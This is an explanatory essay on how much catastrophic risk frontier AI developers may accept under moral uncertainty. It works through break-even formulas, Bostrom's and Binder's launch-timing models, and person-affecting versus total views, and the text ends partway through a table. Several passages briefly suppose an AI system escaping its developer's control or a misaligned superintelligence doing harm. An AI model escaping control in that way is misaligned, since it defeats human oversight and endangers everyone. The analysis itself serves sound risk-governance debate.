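# Moral uncertainty and how much catastrophic risk AI developers may accept

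## Stating the decision: what is released, what could go wrong and compared with what

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. A few companies build them and must decide before each release whether the system is safe enough for others to use. For most products, that decision concerns injuries, recalls and lawsuits, but for frontier AI it may also concern catastrophe, here meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. A future system might help a terrorist group build a biological weapon, or escape its developer's control and do enormous harm on its own. Nobody can show that the chance of this is zero, so a company that releases a system accepts some level of risk, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. This is true even if the company never states that level as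 a number.

How small the risk of catastrophe must be to be acceptable depends partly on ethics, and the answer differs by many orders of magnitude between ethical theories. Someone who cares only about people now alive will calculate it differently from someone who also counts every generation that extinction would prevent. Someone who thinks that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent may refuse to calculate it at all. The person making the decision may be unsure which view is right but still has to decide by the release date.

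### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about morals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will very likely relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. She ought to prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best of the three, because killing the patient would be so much worse than missing a complete cure. Philosophers call Jill's uncertainty empirical because it is about a matter of fact.

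*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do in each case, but she may still be morally uncertain about whether she has to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

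A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Alice might have a credence of 0.4 in a demanding theory, on which she must buy the nets, and 0.6 in a relaxed theory, on which she may do as she likes. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a given theory. On the demanding theory, the nets are far more choiceworthy than the meal. Suppose that on the relaxed theory the meal is slightly more choiceworthy. Alice can then think the relaxed theory is more likely to be true and still see a case for buying the nets, for much the same reason that Jill picks drug A. It is disputed whether she should reason this way, and it is not always possible, because some theories only rank options and don't give a measure of how far apart they are.

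Most large decisions involve both kinds of uncertainty. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) uses the example of COVID-19 lockdowns. Governments did not know how well a lockdown would work or what it would do to the economy. They also did not know how to weigh health against liberty, or the interests of one part of the population against those of another. An AI release also involves both kinds. Further testing can reduce a company's uncertainty about whether its safeguards will hold, but not its uncertainty about how much weight to give to people who have not been born.

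### The break-even risk

Take the simplest version of the decision. The company either releases the system or does not, and a release either succeeds or, with probability p, ends in catastrophe. Let b be the gain from success and l the loss from catastrophe, both on one theory's own scale of choiceworthiness and both measured against not releasing. If the theory weighs outcomes by their probability, releasing is the better option when

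(1 − p)b > p·l

Adding p·b to both sides gives b > p(b + l), so the company should release if p is below

p* = b / (b + l)

This is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which releasing and not releasing are equally good according to the theory. The denominator, b + l, is the difference in value between a successful release and a catastrophic one. From here on, "the stakes" means this difference.

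Suppose, using invented numbers, that on some theory a successful release is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −999. The break-even risk is then 1/1,000, or 0.1%. The company should release if the risk is 0.05%, because the expected gain is 0.9995 − 0.4995 = 0.5, but not if the risk is 0.2%, because the expected gain is 0.998 − 1.998 = −1.

Only the ratio of loss to gain matters here. A loss equal to the gain puts the break-even risk at 50%, a loss 99 times as large puts it at 1%, and a loss a million times as large puts it at about one in a million. Multiplying b and l by the same number changes nothing, so it is possible to work out a break-even risk for each theory on its own terms, without deciding how a unit of value in one theory converts into a unit in another. (That problem comes back with force once anyone tries to combine the theories.)

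In the formula, p covers uncertainty about whether the system will cause a catastrophe. Moral uncertainty affects b and l, which also depend on facts, since someone has to estimate what the system would be good for. If the company is unsure about p itself, it should use the average of the values it thinks possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If a company is 90% confident that the risk is 0.01% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 2%, the average is about 0.21%. That is about twice the break-even figure in the invented case, even though the company thinks the true risk is very probably a tenth of the break-even figure.

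The formula allows for only two outcomes, so smaller harms from a successful release must be subtracted from b. It also assumes that a moral theory weighs gains and losses in proportion to their probability. Many people reject this for risks that one party imposes on another. Van de Poel lists rival principles, such as that the people at risk must have given informed consent, or that it must be possible to reverse, repair or compensate for the harm. Extinction fails the second principle at any probability, and on such a view there may be no ratio of b to l to use in the fraction.

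Jill's case shows how much depends on the phrase "measured against not releasing". The Stanford Encyclopedia entry puts the patient's death at −100, a perfect cure at +100 and the partial relief from drug A at +90. If Jill learned more about drug B, her estimate of the chance that it kills might no longer be one half. Compared with drug A, a cure gains 10 and a death loses 190, so the break-even risk, below which she should prescribe B, is 10/200, or 5%. If she had no drug A, and the alternative for the same patient were to leave the complaint untreated at a value of 0, a cure from B would gain 100 and a death would lose 100, so the break-even risk would be 50%.

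### Never, or later

The same thing happens with AI, because "do not release" can mean several things. A company may hold a system back in December and release it in June, give it only to vetted customers, or add safeguards and test again. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that organisations need a criterion for choosing between deployment, delay, restriction and additional mitigation. It adds that the standard tools for such choices, including cost-benefit analysis, remain largely untested for frontier AI.

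Go back to the invented case, with a gain of 1, a loss of 999 and a risk today of 0.05%. Against never releasing, the system passes comfortably, with an expected gain of 0.5. Now suppose that six more months of safety work would cut the risk to 0.02%. The expected gain from the later release is 0.8, less whatever the delay costs. The company should wait unless six months' delay costs more than 0.3, nearly a third of everything the system is good for. In general, waiting is better when

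(p₀ − p₁)(b + l) > c

where p₀ is the risk now, p₁ the risk after waiting and c the cost of the delay. A risk can be half the break-even figure and still be too high, if a cheap way of lowering it is at hand. The break-even risk is a ceiling on what a theory could accept. It does not follow that every risk under the ceiling is fine.

Waiting also carries risks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that every available option is risky. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. A patient who declines it still runs a small risk of dying every day, and one who postpones it may get a more skilful surgeon or may die waiting. Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, then considers when to launch, which depends heavily on how fast safety improves. In the notation used here,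 deaths from diseases that a system would have helped to cure belong in b when the alternative is never launching, and in c when it is launching later. Moral theories disagree about how much weight to give these deaths.

### One release or fifty

Companies release systems repeatedly. A developer that accepts a 0.1% risk of catastrophe on each of 50 independent releases accepts a total risk of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. Fifty releases is not many for the whole industry. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU AI Act's threshold for training compute by the end of 2028. If each independently carried a 0.1% risk, the total would be between about 10% and 26%. Most of them surely carry far less, but the calculation shows that a low risk for each model can still add up to a high total risk.

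The 4.9% figure assumes that the risks are independent and that each release carries the same risk. If all fifty systems shared one flaw, so that either the first release causes a disaster or none does, the total risk would stay at 0.1%. If each system is more capable than the last, the risk per release probably rises, which would make 4.9% too low.

On a theory that simply adds up expected gains and losses, a limit of 0.1% per release is close to the same policy as a limit of just under 5% for a programme of fifty releases, provided that the fiftieth release does as much good as the first. Anyone who would refuse the programme limit should then refuse the limit per release too, but they should weigh the programme's risk against all fifty gains. In the invented case, the programme has a gain of 50 and a loss of 999, so its break-even risk is 50/1,049, or about 4.8%. If later releases do less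 good, the limit per release has to fall too.

Fixed limits cause a different problem. Suppose a moral theory forbids any action whose probability of killing an innocent person exceeds some figure t. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a case from Jackson and Michael Smith in which two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop a skier only by shooting. The skiers may be murderers or merely oblivious, and the theory permits shooting only murderers. For each skier, the chance of innocence is slightly below t, so the marksman may shoot each of them separately. But the chance that at least one is innocent is above t, so the marksman may not fire a single bullet that would go through both. This result is hard to believe, and philosophers call the difficulty the agglomeration problem. A company with a fixed limit per release faces a version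 of it, because whether it stays within the limit can depend on whether it ships one large upgrade or five small ones.

### The whole risk, or the part a release adds

A system's absolute risk is all the risk it poses. Its marginal risk is what it adds to the risk that would exist without it, especially the risk that other developers create. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) says that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because comparisons between systems can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are guesswork.

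The break-even formula shows when the difference matters. Suppose that catastrophe has a probability q even if this company releases nothing. If the company's system is a separate and independent source of danger, the expected gain from releasing it works out as

(1 − q)[(1 − p)b − p·l]

The factor in front makes the gain smaller but cannot change its sign, so the test is still whether p is below p*, and the company may not accept a higher p because others are reckless. Loss of control over an AI system looks like this kind of danger. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping control. Adding a second model like it may raise the chance to about 2%, or higher if the two interact. For the same reason, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which otherwise estimates what language models add to an existing risk, treats loss of control as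 a case with no baseline.

Misuse can be different, because a terrorist refused by one company might get the same help from a competitor's system. In that case, a release adds less than p, and the formula should use roughly the amount added. This argument holds only if the terrorist knows about the competitor's system, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely to hold.

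Where marginal risk is the right measure, someone still has to choose what to compare the system with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Suppose each of ten successive models raises the probability of some disaster by 0.1 percentage points over the one before. Each adds only 0.1 points to the post-AI baseline, but by the tenth model the risk is a full point above the pre-AI baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope and rejects comparison with every model already on the market, because some widely available ones lack adequate safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies use different baselines.

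Koessler and colleagues also worry that if baselines include systems competitors have yet to release, each company could end up behaving recklessly partly because it expects the others to. They warn against stating an increase in risk as a percentage of the baseline, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

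A break-even risk is the result of a calculation, and someone has to turn it into a rule before it can govern what a company does. Existing rules for frontier AI limit different things.

| Threshold | What it limits | Example | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The probability of a harm of given severity | At most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe within a year of release (invented) | Stating what is acceptable |
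| Capability threshold | What a model can do without extra safeguards | The model can guide a novice through acquiring a biological weapon | Triggering safeguards, or a pause |
| Compute threshold | The amount of computation in training | 10²⁵ floating-point operations, in the EU AI Act | Picking out models for closer scrutiny |

The break-even risk is a candidate for a risk threshold. Compute and capability thresholds are proxies, since training compute is a rough guide to capability and capability is a rough guide to risk. They are attractive because people can measure compute and capability. Before a model exists, its developer can estimate its training compute, but nobody can reliably estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe.

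Compute is the weaker stand-in and is getting weaker. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* recounts that when the EU AI Act was drafted, pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) made up 90–99% of training compute, and more of it reliably meant a more capable model. Developers have since come to rely on synthetic data, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and additional training in reasoning, and current rules often leave out the compute for these. Compute also doesn't show how widely people will use a model, which is one reason *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against relying on it alone. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends it for detection only: a model above the threshold should trigger notification and a proper risk assessment, and the results should guide the choice of safeguards.

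Capability is closer to what matters, but the same capability can carry very different levels of risk, depending on how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared. Ziosi and colleagues find that most acceptance criteria in frontier AI are still capability thresholds, which mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect the circumstances that make it more or less likely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes the capability that could enable extreme harm from a further threshold for whether the model is fit to deploy with its safeguards in place. Setting that further threshold requires some view of how much risk is too much.

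Koessler and colleagues, who think risk estimates are still too unreliable to decide releases by themselves, suggest using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. A company first chooses a number for the risk it will accept. It then builds a risk model, which describes how a capability could lead to harm, and uses it to find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed that number unless the company adds safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. Choosing the acceptable risk is an ethical decision, and the later steps are engineering and forecasting.

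### What has to be settled first

No theory can give a verdict on "releasing the system" until someone has said what that means. Five things need fixing:

1. The options. These may include restricted access, further safeguards or delay as well as release and cancellation. The value of p for each should be the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards switched on.
2. The severity of harm, and the routes to it that count. A limit for extinction says nothing about an event that kills a thousand people. A limit that covers one route should also be stricter than a limit that covers them all. US rules for rocket launches used to allow 30 in a million for each of three hazards and now allow 100 in a million for the three together, which is nearly the same total.
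3. The time period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would suit a company's business cycle, but point out that a weapons programme may take several years and would then fall outside the limit. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over a decade.
4. The alternative. It may be never releasing, releasing later, or a world in which competitors release anyway, and the last of these needs a date and a list of the systems it includes.
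5. The people exposed. For a nuclear power station, US regulators look at the population within 50 miles. An AI company sells its services worldwide and harm could occur anywhere, so everyone now alive is presumably on the list. Whether people who do not yet exist belong on it as well is a moral question, and the answer can change l by many orders of magnitude.

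## Working out what is acceptable if only people now alive count

On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction would be terrible on this view because it would kill about eight billion people, but the generations who would never live add nothing to the loss, since people who never exist do not miss anything. If death is the worst that can happen, the most a catastrophe can take from people is the rest of their lives. They will all die eventually even if AI never harms them, so a technology that could postpone their deaths might be worth a very large risk to them.

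Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates how much risk is acceptable if future generations are left out. It also sets aside what it calls "arcane" matters, such as the moral status of digital minds. Bostrom said on the LessWrong forum that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out separately.

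### Forty years against 1,400

The simplest model in the paper is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person now alive has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that with it, new medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, a person would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

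If the launch kills everyone at once with probability p and otherwise succeeds, it gives the average person an expected (1 − p) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years if p is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. The break-even formula gives the same answer, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40.

More generally, launching is better if the risk is below

1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, while q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate m, people live another 1/m years on average, so life without the launch is worth q₀/m₀ and life after a success is worth q₁/m₁. The limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6% if life after the launch is twice as good as now, and to 99.7% if it is ten times as good. Bostrom also considers a more modest success, in which people have 60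 years left instead of 40. The limit is then 33.3%, or 66.7% if life becomes twice as good.

These limits apply to a launch that delivers the full benefits of superintelligence. An ordinary frontier model offers much less. Suppose a release speeds up medical research enough to add two weeks to the average person's remaining life. The break-even risk is then about 0.1%. If it adds a year, the break-even risk is 1/41, or 2.4%. The company might reply that each release is a step towards superintelligence and should be credited with some of those larger benefits, but then it also has to count a share of the larger risk.

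Bostrom's calculation shows only that life expectancy goes up if the risk is below 97%. It does not account for who gains and who loses, or for the option of waiting. Bostrom does not offer 97% as an acceptable level of risk, and told a reader that calling it one could be "highly misleading".

### When waiting makes the system safer

Now let the launch happen at any time t. The risk today is p₀, and safety work removes a fixed fraction g of whatever risk remains each year, so that the risk at time t is p₀e^(−rt), with r = −ln(1 − g). A person's expected remaining years are

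E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)·(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The part before the plus sign is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best moment to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

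If the risk is already below this limit, the best wait is zero. If safety never improves, r is zero and the limit is again 97.1%. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the limit is 18.6%, and at 50% a year it is 3.4%. The waits below are Bostrom's, except for the 31.4 years, which corrects a misprint that a reader found by recomputing the model. The limits in the second column follow from the formula.

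| Risk removed each year | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk today is 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

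The option of waiting lowers the limit from 97% to somewhere between 1% and 69%, depending on how fast safety improves, because waiting does people fairly little harm. With 40 years left on average, each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in the next year. That matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so at a risk of about 20%, a year's delay reduces each person's chance of benefiting by roughly two percentage points. The delay is worthwhile if a year of safety work reduces the risk by more than that.

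Some readers objected that the figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary, and that a larger one would have made an immediate launch look right almost everywhere. A larger figure does push the limit towards 100% in the never-or-now model, but it makes little difference once waiting is possible. If a successful launch gave people a million years each and safety improved by 10% a year, the limit would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because people who expect to gain so much also have a strong reason to make sure they get it.

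*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) reaches a similar rule for humanity as a whole, which is to deploy when the relative gain in the chance of success from waiting equals the background rate of extinction. Individuals die at a far higher rate than any plausible rate of human extinction from other causes, so the person-affecting calculation favours deploying much sooner.

### When distant or extra years are worth less

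Most of the value of a 1,400-year life lies in the distant future, so that value shrinks quickly for anyone who cares less about later years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 years of life expectancy are worth about 18 years today, and 1,400 are worth only about 33. The never-or-now limit therefore falls from 97% to 44%. With this discount rate, Bostrom finds that someone facing a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year should wait 29 years, whereas without discounting they should launch at once. Discounting makes little difference when safety progress is faster. If the same initial risk falls by 10% a year, the wait increases from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

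If life after the launch is also twice as good, the highest acceptable risk when the choice is to launch now or never rises back to 72%. If the improvement is large enough, the effect of discounting reverses, and a higher discount rate favours an earlier launch because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

People may also value extra years less the more they already have. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, although the expected number of years is the same. Bostrom represents this with a standard formula from economics, in which x discounted, quality-adjusted years have a value of

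x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

and γ measures how fast the value of extra years falls off. He takes γ = 0.26 from health economics, which means that doubling x raises its value by about 67% instead of 100%. With a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good, the never-or-now limit goes from 72% to about 61%. If safety improves by 10% a year, the best wait at an initial risk of 20% goes from nothing to 1.1 years, and at 50% from 6.7 to 8.4 years. The risk that remains at the best launch date is still substantial. For initial risks of 20% or more, it is between 18% and 22% if safety improves by 10% a year, and about 4% if it improves by 50%.

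The evidence for γ = 0.26 comes from research on how people value ordinary lengths of life, so applying it to lives of fourteen centuries is a large extrapolation. But a moderately higher value does not change the results much. At γ = 0.35, the highest value Bostrom tries, the 8.4 years increase to 9.0.

### Wealth or longer life

Diminishing returns matter far more if the benefit of AI is higher income. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a utilitarian planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary of the results, the best running time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, and the planner should tolerate much more total risk if the AI also lowers death rates.

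A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an AI makes incomes grow by 8% a year while it runs, but carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. Once it is switched off, incomes stay at the level they have reached. People currently value a year of life at five times a year's income. Running the AI for one more year raises incomes by 8% and gives everyone a 1% risk of losing the rest of their life, so it is worth doing as long as a year of life is worth less than eight times a year's income.

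As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them, and so the value of life measured in income goes up. How fast it does so makes an enormous difference:

- If every doubling of income is worth the same, the planner should stop after about 37 years, when incomes have grown twentyfold and the accumulated risk of extinction is 31%.
- If every doubling is worth half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after five years, when incomes have grown by half and the accumulated risk is 5%.

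In the case where the value of extra income falls off faster, even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a fifth better than it is now, so a single gamble on it would be worth a risk of at most one in six. If the AI instead halved death rates and left incomes unchanged, people would have twice as many years left, each as good as a year is now. A single gamble on that would be worth a risk of up to 50%, however quickly the value of extra income falls off.

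This difference between wealth and life also appears in Jones's earlier paper *Life and Growth* (2016), where he argued that safety becomes a kind of luxury good as societies get richer, and that it can be best to restrain growth to save lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) uses the same mechanism to argue that faster growth can sometimes improve humanity's long-run chances, because a richer society spends more on protecting itself. If a large risk is to be justified by its benefits to people now alive, medical benefits justify it more easily than financial ones.

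### Hurry, then pause

Safety is unlikely to improve at a constant rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress when AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) first exists, because researchers can then study and test the real system instead of its weaker predecessors. He expects progress to slow after that as they solve the easier problems.

In one of the paper's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. After that, it falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 3.6 months, 25% for a year, 10% for five years and 2% from then on. The best pause after AGI arrives is 3.6 months if a launch today would carry a risk of 20%, 1.3 years if the risk would be 50%, and 3 years if it would be 80%. The figures of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur often in the results for other scenarios because the two fastest phases end at those points. The model supports a pause for as long as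 safety work is going unusually well, but how long that will be is an assumption.

Bostrom also considers what happens if people can speed up the arrival of AGI. In the same scenario, with a risk of 20% today, the best plan is to get to AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch comes four years earlier than with the 3.6-month pause, and the risk at launch is about 10% instead of 8%.

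Nobody knows the risk exactly, so Bostrom adds a version of the model in which it could be anything from 1% to 99% and researchers run tests. A system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time, so passing one test is only weak evidence that a system is safe. Across eight scenarios, the average risk at launch with testing is between 4% and 21%. In one of them, testing raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results let people launch two years sooner. Testing still makes people better off on average in that scenario, as it always does in this model.

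All this assumes that somebody can choose the date. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might, for instance, move development to less careful organisations or into military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. He worries least about a pause in which the leading developer spends some of its lead on extra precautions, because it needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. He estimates that current leads are a few months, which would cover the shortest pauses in his results but not the longer ones. For these and other reasons, he says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

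### Old and young, rich and poor

Many people have far more or far less than the average of 40 years left to live. Suppose that one person expects to live 10 more years and another expects 70, and that safety improves by 10% a year. In the undiscounted model, the first should want to launch once the risk is below 48%, while the second should want to wait until it is below 11%. If the risk is 20% today, the first should want to launch now and the second should want to wait more than five years. A LessWrong post, *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, points out that Western politics is something of a gerontocracy, which gives the people in charge an extra incentive to rush.

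Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch. People who are poor, sick or old have less to lose if things go wrong and more to gain if they go well, and many of them may die before the odds improve.

The argument depends on whether old people are worse off, which could be disputed because they have already had more years. Bostrom's counterexample to this objection is a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will each die at 30 unless given the only dose of a drug that would let the recipient live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because of having lived less. Counting total lifespan instead treats the two equally, and in rich countries it tends to give the young less priority, because they can expect to live longer in total than most people who are old now.

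The view that most strongly favours a later launch is that a life is like a cup, full at about 70. Dying before then is a misfortune, but living far beyond it adds little. On this view, much of the value of a 1,400-year life disappears, and the young have the most to lose from an early launch. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would then be significantly later, but he rejects the view because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to prevent. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence about whether a seventh century would be worth as much as a seventh decade.

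The model also gives the long life to everyone. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that only 1% of people get it and everybody else goes on as before. The average gain would then be 13.6 years and the break-even risk 25%. But for the 99% who gain nothing, no risk is worth taking. Bostrom says questions about who would benefit, as distinct from when, are outside the paper's scope.

One reader took the problem of averages further. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can stand for the expected fraction of people killed. In the simple model, a launch with a 97% risk of killing everyone is then equivalent to one that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Almost anyone would call the second launch monstrous, even though it leaves survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population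 differently from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These replies are fair, but they bring in moral considerations that the model leaves out.

### Children, and the survival of humanity

People now alive care about more than their own remaining years. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch may prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom answers that younger people love their parents and grandparents too, so concern for family may roughly cancel out.

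That reply does not cover the wish that humanity should continue, which has no obvious counterpart on the other side. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that the analysis leaves out his concern for future generations. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of being killed in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. He also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent, and calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as merely the result of a calculation.

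Häggström offers no survey to support his guess about the average person. In the discussion of Bostrom's post, one reader argued that most people do not care much about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues. Participants in that study, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Another reader pointed out that governments plan for people not yet born when they set climate policy and store nuclear waste. None of this settles how much weight the wish deserves, partly because something can matter a great deal without being uniquely bad.

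The effect of the weight is easier to work out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person values humanity's survival as highly as 40 more years of their own life. The loss from extinction doubles to 80 years, but the never-or-now limit falls only from 97.1% to 94.4%. The limit would fall to 1% only if each person valued humanity's survival as highly as about 134,600 more years of their own life, nearly a hundred times the lifespan on offer.

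The timing model is much more sensitive. One reader rebuilt it to see how long people would wait if they gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait went from 8 months to 11 years. Expected remaining life fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch was about 6% instead of 19%. In every case in Bostrom's undiscounted table, the wait became at least four years. The sacrifice is real, since on the model's assumptions nearly a quarter of the people now alive would die during an 11-year wait. But the result shows that the case for hurrying depends on people giving almost no weight to anything beyond their own lifespans. Bostrom agreed that people have wishes about what happens beyond their lifespans, and said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis of how to minimise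 existential risk, which he had left for possible later work.

Another objection, raised by several readers, is that a failed launch could leave people alive in conditions worse than death, for example in permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life now is good, the loss would be 1,440 years instead of 40, and the never-or-now limit would be about 49%. On the other hand, Bostrom points out that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case the tolerable probability of misalignment is higher than the tolerable probability of extinction.

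### If medicine improves anyway

The 40-year figure is based on people continuing to die at today's rates unless someone launches superintelligence. If there is instead some chance s that other research will give people now alive the same 1,400 years, the never-or-now limit becomes 97.1% × (1 − s). A 50% chance would lower it to about 49%.

The effect on timing can be larger, because waiting does less harm if fewer people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI, since most people could expect to live to see it. This holds even before the treatment exists, as long as people can foresee it. If AGI already exists and launching it today would carry a 50% risk, an immediate fall in death rates to the level of a healthy 20-year-old lengthens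 the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate.

A reader complained that the paper models the speed of safety progress in great detail but gives no estimate of how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is. Bostrom replied that progress in the field has been slow and that expensive treatments would take time to reach most of the world. He also thinks that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which he considers another reason to put any pause as late as possible. That possibility weakens a company's case for taking a large risk on its next system, because the more its existing models can do for medicine, the less people lose by waiting.

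## Working out what is acceptable if future generations count

On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, and a good life in the year 5000 adds as much to the sum as a good life now. Extinction is, on this view, far worse than the deaths of eight billion people alone, because it also prevents every good life that would have come later.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives that might be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If people settled it and each star supported ten billion of them, 10²³ people could be alive at once, and each second of delay in settling it would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If computers could run human minds, each second of delay would mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives.

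These figures are a weaker argument for haste than they seem, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay loses only a tiny part of what they could support. If the settled future would last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, while an extra percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of it on average, as much as a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom concludes that a total utilitarian should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed.

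The number of people does not affect this comparison, so the ratio is the same whether humanity settles other galaxies or spends a billion years on Earth. If a release brings all later progress forward by a year, its break-even risk is about one in a billion. By comparison, if only people now alive count, a release that adds a year to everyone's life has a break-even risk of 2.4%.

### What it costs never to launch

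None of this supports refusing forever, because humanity may not have a long future without superintelligent AI, which might protect it against engineered pandemics, nuclear war or other AI systems. Let s be the chance that humanity has a long future if nobody ever launches such a system, and suppose that a successful launch guarantees one. Launching is then better than never launching if the risk is below 1 − s. This limit is 0.1% if s is 99.9%, and 50% if s is 50%.

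An ordinary frontier model does not guarantee a long future. If a successful release raises the chance of a long future from s to s + d, the highest acceptable risk is d/(s + d). A model that improves humanity's chances from 80% to 80.1% could justify a risk of about 0.12%. A model that makes people richer and healthier without changing those chances could justify almost no risk.

### When to stop waiting

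Damon Binder's model, which gave humanity as a whole a rule for timing, assumes that people want only to maximise the chance of a long and good future. Each year humanity faces a background risk μ of extinction from other causes. At any time t it can launch a superintelligent system, which either secures the future or ends it. If x is the risk of a launch at time t, the chance of a good outcome is

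e^(−μt)·(1 − x)

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch, and it shrinks at the rate μ. The second grows as safety improves. Waiting helps as long as the second factor grows proportionally faster than the first shrinks, so the best moment comes when the two rates are equal. If the launch risk falls at a constant rate r, this happens when r·x/(1 − x) = μ, or

x = μ/(μ + r)

Anyone facing a higher risk should wait, and anyone facing a lower one should launch. The table shows the resulting limits.

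| Background risk per year | Launch risk falls 1% a year | 3% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
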